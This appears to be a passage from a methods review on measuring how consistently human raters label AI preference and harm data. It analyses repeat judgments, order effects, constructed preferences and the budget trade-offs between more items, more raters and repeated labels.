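*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which presents a dataset of arguments with unstated parts, reports that one rater's mistakes clustered toward the end of each set. The researchers put this down to lapses of attention or overload and left the rater out of the final round. If a study always places its repeats at the end of a session, such tiredness will increase self-disagreement and lower τ. Tiredness can also reduce self-disagreement and raise τ when raters fall back on a habit, such as always choosing the middle score.

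Repeats can't expose an influence that is present on both occasions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress at work could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, so that averaging over raters wouldn't remove the effect. The paper offers this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and doesn't measure the effect. If the hypothesis is right, stressed raters would give the same stress-driven answer twice. An effect shared by all raters would shift the overall lean μ, while an effect confined to one contractor's staff would look like persistent disagreement between raters. The paper notes that the available datasets usually can't be used to check this because they lack records of time on task, breaks or what raters had seen earlier.

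### Raters who don't return

People who come back for a second round may be more careful than those who don't. Abercrombie and colleagues found self-agreement of 74.2%, but only among the 16 raters who finished. If the 14 who dropped out would have agreed with themselves only 65% of the time, the figure for all 30 would have been about 70%. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is even more vulnerable to this problem, because it involved ten people while the main study drew on 87.

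τ will be too high if analysts estimate self-disagreement from the careful raters who finish but between-rater disagreement from everyone. Using the finishers for both estimates removes the mismatch, but the result then describes only the kind of person who comes back. Analysts can get some idea of how those who left differ from those who finished by checking whether they were faster, or agreed less with others, in the first round.

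### Swapping sides

Raters may favor a response because of where it appears. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (2024), raters preferred the second response slightly more often, by 5.1%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, or that the response read last made a stronger impression. Showing the pair again with the sides swapped can separate these explanations, because a rater who prefers a response for its quality should still choose it in its new position. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options swapped, and human judgments were over 90% consistent on average.

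Swapping the sides also makes a side habit look like inconsistency. In the earlier example, 40% of raters firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B, and 20% have no preference but always click the first response. The true τ is 0.8. No one changes their answer if the sides stay the same, but 20% do if the sides are swapped. If the undecided raters had guessed with even odds, 10% would have changed, so keeping the sides understates self-disagreement by as much as swapping them overstates it.

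Swapping the sides for a random half of the repeats fixes this and makes average self-disagreement 10%. If the first layout was also random, raters split evenly and disagree with one another 50% of the time, which gives the correct value, τ = 2 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.8.

This works for any side habit that adds s to a rater's average answer m in one layout and subtracts s in the other. The average product of the two answers is m² + s² when the sides stay the same and m² − s² when they are swapped. The mean of these is m², as the formula for τ requires. Subtracting the same-side disagreement rate from the swapped-side rate gives the average of s², which directly measures the strength of the side habits.

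*DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting the biases of AI judges, explains that analysts who use the Bradley-Terry model can add a term to account for display order. A single term captures only the raters' average preference for one side, so if some raters favor the left and others the right, each rater needs a separate term.

### A protocol for collecting repeats

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* provides a good model for repeating judgments. The researchers showed raters some pairs again with the two responses in reverse order. They chose these repeats from at least three levels of similarity, spread them through a session of 41 or 42 pairs, and never put one first or last. As an attention check, each rater also saw two pairs of identical responses, and raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. A study of preferences should keep most of this design but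 wait longer before repeating a pair and reverse the order in only half of the repeats.

Researchers should choose the items to repeat before they see any labels. A random sample from each of several difficulty levels works well, with difficulty estimated by, for example, the gap between two reward-model scores. If close pairs are more likely to be chosen, the analysis has to give them proportionally less weight. At least two raters, and preferably more, should repeat each item. Raters should finish their training before they start, and the instructions should stay the same until all the repeats have been collected.

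Most repeats can come one to two weeks after the first judgment. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks after reviewing earlier studies, but nobody has shown that this is the best interval, so it is worth randomly assigning a few repeats to the same session, with at least 12 items in between, and a few to a month later. If self-agreement drops in the first week and then levels off, memory was probably inflating the early figure. If it keeps falling, raters' views are probably changing.

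On the second occasion, raters should see the stored responses in a new random order, mixed with new items, without their earlier answers or any sign of which items are repeats. Afterward, researchers can ask them which items they recognized and whether they remembered their earlier answers.

For each judgment, the log should contain:

- a code for the rater, and the exact text of both responses
- which response was on which side
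- the time, the position in the session and the seconds spent
- recent breaks and other labeling work that day
- the version of the instructions
- the answer, including any tie or abstention

Published results should state how many raters started and finished, and how long they actually waited between the first judgment and the repeat. Self-agreement and between-rater agreement should cover the same raters and items over similar gaps in time. Results should give separate figures for same-side and swapped repeats, and for each wait. Confidence intervals should account for each rater and each item contributing many judgments.

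Finally, researchers can show how much their estimate of τ depends on raters remembering their earlier answers. With measured disagreement of 21% within raters and 40% between them, τ is 0.38 if raters copied none of their earlier answers, 0.31 if they copied 15% and 0.20 if they copied 30%.

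## Does a changed answer mean error, or no settled preference?

The methods so far count any variation in a rater's answers that doesn't last as within-rater variation, whatever its cause. A rater who changes an answer may have a stable preference but report it imperfectly. The rater may instead form a preference only when asked, based on whatever stands out at the time. Or the rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it.

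These explanations predict different results when researchers repeat, reword or reorder a question, and they call for different uses of the label.

| Explanation | Same question again | New wording | New order | Use of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error around a stable preference | Answers scatter around a fixed value | No more change than a plain repeat | No more change than a plain repeat | Average it with others |
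| Preference built on the spot | Fairly stable if the same features stand out | Answers shift, often the same way for many raters | Answers may shift | Improve the question, and treat the answer as tied to its wording |
| No opinion | Close to chance | Close to chance | Close to chance, or follows a habit such as clicking the first response | Leave it out or give it little weight |

Repeating the same comparison is a weak test on its own because it doesn't distinguish a rater with no opinion from one who finds the two responses equally good.

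### Preferences built on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked for them. In one, run in a Las Vegas casino, people compared two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise lost 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise lost 5. Both bets win nine chips on average.

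People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but these figures imply that only about 11% of those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher.

Slovic argues that because a price is an amount of money, naming one draws attention to the size of the payoff. In a later study, replacing cash prizes with non-cash ones such as cinema passes cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%.

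In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people also answered in two formats. They talked with four AI models at once, then ranked the conversations and rated each on a slider from 0 to 100. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. But ratings and rankings put the four models in the same order overall, so the change of format didn't systematically favor one model the way it favored the long shot in the casino. Careless use of the slider could explain much of the mismatch.

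A preference formed during one decision may not last until the next. Simon (2008) found that preference changes had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The preferences returned to a baseline, though, so people can form a preference while deciding and still have a stable underlying one.

Raters may also feel little attachment to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 raters choose between pairs of AI responses and explain each choice on the next page. On 200 trials, that page presented the rejected response as their choice. Raters failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. However, raters did not judge the pairs a second time, and many might have made the same choice again. The explanation page also showed only one response, so they may have forgotten which text they had picked.

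Wu's result also makes a reassuring figure from *PRISM-X* harder to interpret. Two years after describing how they wanted AI to behave, 92% of participants agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. They had just read the statement and knew it was theirs, which may have encouraged them to agree. Nearly half edited it when they had the chance, although most edits were small.

### No opinion at all

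In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) compared the answers the same Americans gave to policy questions in surveys two years apart. For many people on many issues, the two answers were almost unrelated. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

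In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that human feedback contains many non-attitudes and constructed preferences, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine labels. Their evidence comes from two public datasets.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and scored the responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the rater. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters each scored the same 150 prompts once, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

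Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These figures don't measure how often raters disagree with themselves, because most of the pairs are not repeats. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained identical responses. In almost all the others, the rater had given different scores to different responses to the same prompt, as raters should if one response is better.

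The PRISM rate is also uncertain. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs that meet the same similarity threshold, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. PRISM raters scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, so these pairs may mostly be different responses to one message. If so, the 55% mostly measures how sharply raters distinguish between responses. The median rater's 56.4% is close to this figure and may have the same problem.

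The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in some of those seven, the two prompts deserve different scores. The dataset's creators had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues expected a difference in four of the seven pairs. For example, they thought a question about what personal details a school records should score higher than one about how it records grades.

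By the definitions in their appendix, scores differed by more than 15 points about 219 times, and about 106 of those differences were in the expected direction. That leaves about 113 of 673, or 17%, as possible inconsistencies.

### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to true repeats, those with the same prompt, response and model. This left 44 cases, in which the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They judged what each message was about, how good the response was, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it, then sorted the cases into four classes.

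| Class | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

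A score for the greeting, for example, probably carries little information about anyone's values. But the 57% applies only to inconsistent repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

The classes also depend more on the content than on how raters behaved. Ghafouri and colleagues put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the no-opinion class, because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They put none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks in that class. This pattern follows largely from how they defined the classes, though they see it as support for them.

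The size of the gaps doesn't separate the classes either. Pairs of random scores from the whole scale that were at least 15 points apart would differ by about 43 points on average. The average gap was 36.5 points for the no-opinion cases and 33.1 for the constructed preferences, so the two classes look much alike and neither looks completely random.

Some of the 44 may not come from separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM raters scored two responses from the same model side by side, and the model could have produced the same text twice. Several of the 44 are replies to mid-conversation remarks that a rater is unlikely to have typed twice. A rater who scored identical neighboring responses differently might have been searching for a difference or might not have read both, but this wouldn't be evidence that their opinion had changed over time. The greeting received three scores, so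 it must have appeared in at least two turns. Even then, a rater might have scored it lower because a better reply appeared next to it. PRISM groups responses by message, so researchers could check how many of the 44 come from a single turn.

The formal version of the argument is also too strict, because it requires a genuine preference to produce the same answer almost every time. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, even raters with lasting priorities sometimes changed their answers to controversial scenarios. An unstable answer may come from someone with real but closely balanced priorities.

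### Rewording the same request

The PluriHarms pairs are a better test of constructed preferences, because three of the seven contain what Ghafouri and colleagues consider the same request in different words.

| Request | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
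| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

If wording shapes preferences, it should often push many raters in the same direction. Only the reactor request shows this clearly. The first wording mentions ignoring alarms, and the second mentions maximizing power output, which may sound less dangerous to someone who doesn't know how reactors work. One rater scored them 100 and 0. For the app request, the two wordings have nearly equal averages even though many raters scored them very differently, which is what random error would produce.

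The comparison lacks a baseline, because no PluriHarms rater scored the same prompt twice. A fifth of raters might have changed their score for the app by more than 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same. A single researcher also decided which pairs were equivalent, and may have overlooked differences between the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own survey of 15 people with two reworded pairs, and found a statistically significant shift for one pair. That survey didn't repeat any prompt with the same wording either.

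A better study would have each rater judge some items again in the same words and others in new words, after the same delay. If raters change their answers equally often on both sets of items, the wording is not responsible. If they change more answers on the reworded items, the difference measures the effect of rewording, much as swapping the sides of a comparison measures a rater's tendency to favor one side. A shift in the average answer would show that the new wording pushed many raters the same way.

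### Consistent raters and harsh raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at how inconsistency affects verdicts about harm. PluriHarms has no repeat ratings, so they measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this variance by the variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores, and called the result an inconsistency ratio. Raters with above-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the rest. The correlation between the ratio and a rater's average score was −0.65.

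They conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because more inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively. But the ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would give the same prompt the same score again. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at 95 gets a very low ratio, while someone who carefully separates requests for help from requests for instructions gets a higher one. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts with different levels of harm, so variation within a theme may reflect good judgment.

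The limits of the scale could also produce part of the correlation. Suppose a lenient rater scores four prompts on a harmful theme 70, 80, 90 and 100, and four others 0, 20, 40 and 60. A harsher rater sees the same differences but scores everything 20 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, and so gives the harmful prompts 90, 100, 100 and 100. Dividing each rater's variance on the theme by their overall variance doesn't remove this effect, because the limit compresses the scores on the harmful theme much more than the rest. The ratio is about 0.14 for the lenient rater and 0.03 for the harsher one, although both would repeat their scores perfectly.

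To see whether this could change decisions, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives different figures. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Those add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% probably combines the two comparisons.

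Removing the more lenient half of raters would push some borderline prompts over the threshold even if every rater were perfectly consistent. PluriHarms contains many such prompts by design. The simulation shows that the choice of raters affects verdicts, but not that inconsistency is the cause. A fairer test would compare raters with equal average scores and use real repeats to measure consistency.

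### Noise models, averaging and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that existing methods can already handle inconsistent labels, for example by extending the Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each rater and item. They reply that a single noise model would blur the distinction between non-attitudes, which contain no information about values, and constructed preferences, which contain some as long as the wording stays the same. This is a good reason to collect different data, but not to give up on statistical models. A model can include a term for wording, as it can for display order, but it can estimate that term only if the study used more than one wording.

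The objection that inconsistencies average out in large datasets holds for random error, but not for a shift that many raters share. Raters without an opinion have a limited effect if they are equally likely to pick either response. If 30% of raters guess this way and the rest favor response A by 70% to 30%, A still wins with 64% of the vote, though this understates its lead among raters with an opinion. In contrast, about 90 people scored both reactor prompts, and the average scores still differed by 15 points. Adding raters would make the estimate of that gap more precise but wouldn't close it.

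Inattention is a simpler explanation, and the measurement artifacts among the 44 cases suggest it is sometimes the right one. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently. The results for the Goldman Sachs prompts support this reply. Someone clicking at random would give two scores more than 30 points apart about half the time, so the 5% observed on these prompts means that at most about 10% of raters clicked at random. Random clicking at that rate would explain only about 5 of the 24 percentage points for the reactor prompts. Raters may still have read the technical prompts less carefully, and neither this comparison nor a general attention check would rule that out.

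### Stable answers to a different question

A rater can be perfectly consistent and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will pass any test of consistency. Psychologists distinguish a measure's reliability, which includes its stability, from its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Repeated judgments provide evidence only about reliability.

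Persistent disagreement also includes differences in how raters interpret the task. PRISM deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes a response good, so persistent disagreement among its raters could come from different values, different interpretations, or both.

Raters can also share values and interpret the instructions the same way but hold different beliefs about the facts. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take either a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer route. A rater who trusts the car's driving may prefer the cliff road, and one who doesn't may prefer the detour, although both want the car to arrive quickly and safely. In an experiment, changing human raters' beliefs about what an AI agent could do significantly changed their preferences. Two raters with different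 beliefs could disagree on every repeat until they learned how well the car drives.

A habit that all raters share is even harder to detect, because it lowers neither within-rater nor between-rater agreement. In *PRISM-X*, the odds that a participant chose a first response rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. People may value the extra detail or mistake length for quality.

To find differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria and reached their judgments. They also suggest replacing broad criteria with narrower ones, such as asking separately whether a response is accurate, complete and clearly written. If raters agree on each narrower question but disagree about "helpful", they weigh or interpret helpfulness differently, which repeating the original question could not show. With enough data, researchers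 can also use differential item functioning analysis, which compares people from different groups who give similar answers overall and looks for items on which the groups still differ.

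## Should a budget buy more items, more raters or repeat judgments?

A developer who wants accurate scores should usually pay for new raters or new items, and repeat judgments only help when raters are expensive to add. Measuring how much disagreement is lasting requires some repeats, but a small set is enough.

### A new rater or a second judgment

Suppose the same n_r raters judge every item in a fixed set, n times each. The error variance of an item's average is then:

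error variance = σ²_RI / n_r + σ²_E / (n_r·n)

As before, σ²_RI measures differences in taste and σ²_E measures inconsistency. Differences in leniency, σ²_R, matter only if each item has its own raters, in which case σ²_R + σ²_RI replaces σ²_RI.

For a fixed number of judgments per item (n_r·n), only the taste term depends on how many raters make them. So if every judgment costs the same, a new rater is better than a repeat unless raters have no particular tastes, in which case the two are equally good. The table shows this for six judgments per item, using the components from the earlier worked example (0.3 for taste and 0.5 for inconsistency).

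| Design | Taste | Inconsistency | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters, once | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Three raters, twice | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Two raters, three times | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One rater, six times | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The same formula shows how many raters judging once can be replaced by one rater's repeated judgments. In this example, two judgments from one rater replace 0.8 / 0.55, or about 1.5, raters judging once, and five replace two. Even an unlimited number would replace only 1 + σ²_E / σ²_RI, or about 2.7.

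### Averaging one person's guesses

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) tests this limit on questions with a known answer. It analyzes about 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain's yearly competition, in which visitors guessed how many small objects were in a large transparent container. Many guessed more than once. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but the average of ten guesses from one person was less accurate than the average of two guesses from different people.

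Some of that improvement came from people learning between guesses. Without that learning, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would reduce error only as much as averaging single guesses from 1.46 to 1.57 people. By the formula above, lasting personal error therefore had about twice the variance of passing inconsistency.

If leniency counts as error, the limit also equals one divided by the lasting share of disagreement. For the offensiveness of disputed texts, the lasting share was 19%, so endless repeats from one rater would reduce error as much as about five raters judging once each. For liking abstract paintings, the share was 71%, so they would be equivalent to only 1.4 raters. Averaging repeats therefore helps more when raters are less consistent with themselves.

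Averaging one person's guesses became a popular idea after a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler. They asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports that the average of the two guesses had a lower mean squared error than the first guess alone, by 8% when the second guess was immediate and 18% when it came three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and found that averaging helped in both conditions.

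The researchers in these experiments explicitly asked for a different second guess, which makes people look less consistent than they would if they simply answered again. The same is true of dialectical bootstrapping, which asks people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. According to Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think*, averaging the two estimates gave about half the benefit of adding a second person. A developer could use such a prompt to improve scores, but not to measure within-rater variation.

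It is less clear whether waiting longer between repeat judgments helps. In the casino data, the correlation between a person's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when they were made together to about 0.5 after several weeks, and the benefit of averaging rose from 16–18% to about 30%. But people chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, participants decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. Combining a participant's repeated decisions improved accuracy, and combining different people's decisions improved it more. Spacing the repeats over several days was not significantly better than spacing them by minutes.

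Training can remove the benefit of averaging a person's repeat judgments. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging a person's own estimates helped when that person was untrained. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate, and each person's estimates varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging across people still did.

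At the other extreme, Herzog (2014) describes an early experiment in which the errors in one person's repeated rankings were as independent as errors from different people. Repeating a judgment therefore helped as much as adding a rater, as happens when σ²_RI is zero.

### When raters are expensive to add

So far, every judgment has cost the same. In practice, a new rater may need training, a background check or a rare qualification before judging anything. Spread over a fixed set of items, this adds a cost of c_r per item for each rater, on top of c_j for each judgment. The spending per item is:

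cost = n_r·(c_r + c_j·n)

More raters reduce the error variance in the same proportion as they increase the cost. Multiplying the two therefore cancels n_r and leaves a quantity that depends only on n, the number of times each rater judges an item:

error variance × cost = (σ²_RI + σ²_E / n)·(c_r + c_j·n)

The best n makes this product as small as possible. Expanding it gives two terms that depend on n, which are σ²_RI·c_j·n and σ²_E·c_r / n. The first grows with n and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

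best n = √(c_r·σ²_E / (c_j·σ²_RI))

Suppose a project has 50 items, training a rater costs $200 and each judgment costs $1. Training costs $4 per item, so c_r / c_j is 4. With components of 0.3 and 0.5, the best n is √(4 × 0.5 / 0.3), or about 2.6. The table compares whole numbers of judgments at equal spending.

| Judgments per rater and item | Error variance compared with one judgment |
|---|---|
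| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 6 | 96% |

For example, $1,750 pays for seven raters who judge everything once or five who judge everything three times. The error variance is 0.114 with seven raters and 0.093 with five, about 18% lower. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the first repeat.

The advantage holds only in small projects. A second judgment is worthwhile only if c_r / c_j is greater than 2σ²_RI / σ²_E, which is 1.2 here. With $200 of training, the project must have fewer than about 167 items to meet this condition. When each rater labels thousands of responses, training adds very little to the cost of each label, and repeats would waste money if the only aim were accurate scores.

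Memory and training can both reduce the benefit of repeat judgments. If raters copy 30% of their earlier answers from memory, a second judgment lowers the error variance by about 6% instead of 17%. Training can make raters more consistent, as it did for Fiechter and Kornell's participants. If it reduced σ²_E from 0.5 to 0.1, the best n would fall to about 1.2, and a single judgment would be the better choice despite the cost of training.

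Sometimes no more raters are available, for example when only five people have the right expertise. Repeat judgments are then the only way to make the scores of a fixed set of items more precise, but they can't reduce the error variance below σ²_RI / 5.

### When to buy new items instead

The calculation changes when the developer doesn't need an accurate score for each item. A developer comparing two models to find the better one, for instance, wants an average over all the prompts that users might send. Any set of prompts is only a sample, and judging the same prompts more precisely doesn't make the sample more representative.

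If N items each have K raters who judge nothing else, the variance of the overall average is:

σ²_I / N + (σ²_R + σ²_RI + σ²_E) / (N·K)

The second term depends only on the total number of judgments, N·K. The first term falls as the number of items rises, so for a fixed number of judgments, one rater per item is best when new items are free. With the components from the worked example and 1,000 judgments, the variance is 0.0015 for 1,000 items with one rater each and 0.0039 for 200 items with five.

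Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared rating more documents with collecting more ratings per document in machine translation. For each of 181 documents, three professional translators marked errors in translations by up to 15 systems. The researchers then sampled from these ratings to simulate smaller studies, and measured how often the statistically significant differences between systems in one study all pointed the same way in another. At the same total cost, rating each document once consistently gave more stable results than having two translators rate half as many documents.

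A repeat from the same translator would probably have done even worse than a second translator, since it would still reflect the first one's taste. Riley and colleagues also found large gains from having the same person rate every system's translation of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. Their raters were experts, and they warn that results may differ for less experienced people or other tasks.

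Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for comparing two classifiers that answer yes or no. They assume that each item has a correct answer, each label is more likely right than wrong, and raters are drawn independently. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. A numerical search over more than four billion settings suggested that this also holds for small budgets.

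For example, if raters are right 80% of the time, the majority of three raters is right about 90% of the time, which makes the measured gap in accuracy between the classifiers 32% larger. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces random error by a factor of √3, which helps as much as making the gap 73% larger. Even when raters barely do better than chance, the most favorable case for voting, a majority of three increases the gap by only 50%.

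The result can fail if label errors favor the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. The cost of items can be handled with the same method as the cost of raters. If each item costs c_i to obtain:

best K = √(c_i·(σ²_R + σ²_RI + σ²_E) / (c_j·σ²_I))

With the components from the worked example, the best K is 3 when an item costs as much as six judgments. An item could cost that much if experts have to write each prompt, but it costs almost nothing if a developer samples prompts from existing conversations and generates responses automatically.

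Similar tradeoffs arise when training a model on labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld argue that classifiers often become more accurate when trained on one noisy label for each of many items. They find that extra labels per item can still be important, depending on the type of classifier, rater accuracy and the budget.

### When the spread of opinion matters

A single label per item is a poor choice when the developer wants to know how opinion divides on each item. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic, the share of five raters who call it toxic has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The standard error falls to 10 points with 25 raters and 5 points with 100.

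Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied the trade-off between items and raters with simulations based on seven datasets of human ratings. One simulated model gave answers from the same distribution as the raters, and another gave slightly distorted answers. The researchers checked how many items and raters a test needed to detect that the first model was better. When they compared average ratings on each item, it could be worthwhile to spend a fixed budget on as many as 100 raters per item. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item. When they counted only how often each model came closer to the raters' average, extra items helped more than extra raters.

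In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They fitted simulations to five sets of labels and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters per item. For every set, at least one way of comparing the models reached statistical significance with 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

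The best design depended on the measure. Accuracy compares each model's most common answer with the raters', while total variation compares the full split of answers. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance and the number of raters per item with the lowest p-value at that budget. The last column shows how many items this leaves for total variation.

| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Raters per item | Total variation: budget | Raters per item | Items |
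|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that developers should buy more items to compare majority votes and more raters to capture the range of opinion. This is reasonable general advice, but the table's last column is a reason not to copy the exact numbers, because one tweet is not enough to choose between two models, even with 240 raters.

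The simulation needs so few items because it distorts the worse model's answers to the same degree on every item. Real models often do better on some items and worse on others, so a developer needs many items to find out which model is better overall. K in these simulations is also both the number of raters and the number of answers from each model. Some of the benefit of a larger K therefore comes from measuring the models' answers more precisely, which doesn't require more raters.

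The results also depend on how reliability is measured. For total variation, the same five budgets gave the narrowest confidence intervals with one to eight raters per item. In another simulation, which used 2,500 toxicity labels, comparing models by total variation identified the better one 86% of the time with one rater per item, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. The evidence for buying more than ten raters per item is therefore weaker than the main result suggests, although a developer who wants to report how opinion splits on individual items still needs many raters for each.

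### Raters who label many items

The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* treat every label as if it came from a different person. In most projects, raters judge many items and bring the same leniency and habits to all of them, so a thousand labels from ten raters contain less information about the wider population than one label from each of a thousand raters.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. They repeatedly drew new datasets at random from existing ones, using three schemes:

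| Scheme | How it chooses labels |
|---|---|
| One panel | Draws a set of items and a single set of raters, then uses those raters' labels on every item |
| Separate raters | Draws items, then draws raters separately for each item, ignoring who they are |
| Batches | Draws groups of items that the same people labeled, then draws items and raters within each group |

The first scheme suits DICES, where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. The third suits the toxicity data, where the same people labeled comments in batches of 20. The second does not account for raters' habits across items, so it is a baseline for both.

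On DICES, with 5,000 labels and 40 raters per conversation, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 with separate raters and 0.045 with one panel. When the simulated models differed less, the difference in accuracy reached significance with 25,000 labels from separate raters, but not with 50,000 from one panel.

On the toxicity data, detecting a difference in accuracy required a budget of 500 labels with separate raters and 2,500 with batches. Both designs used one rater per comment. With separate raters, 500 labels come from 500 independent draws of a rater, but in batches of 20 they come from only 25. If those 25 raters are unusually strict or lenient, adding more comments to their batches won't correct for it.

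The exact budgets may not apply to real evaluations, because the simulation represents each model by another set of people's labels, while a real model's answers don't depend on which raters a developer hires. Only five people labeled each toxicity comment, so simulations with 20 or 40 raters per comment also reuse their labels many times. The general point is still sound, so a planned budget should count raters as well as labels.

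No rater in these datasets judged the same item twice. Drawing a rater twice in the simulation copies the original label, so it can't show whether that person would have changed their answer. These studies can therefore help a developer choose between more items and more raters, but they don't measure the value of repeat judgments.

### A small repeated subset

To learn how much of the variation comes from taste and how much from inconsistency, a developer only needs to repeat a random subset of the judgments and can collect single labels for everything else.

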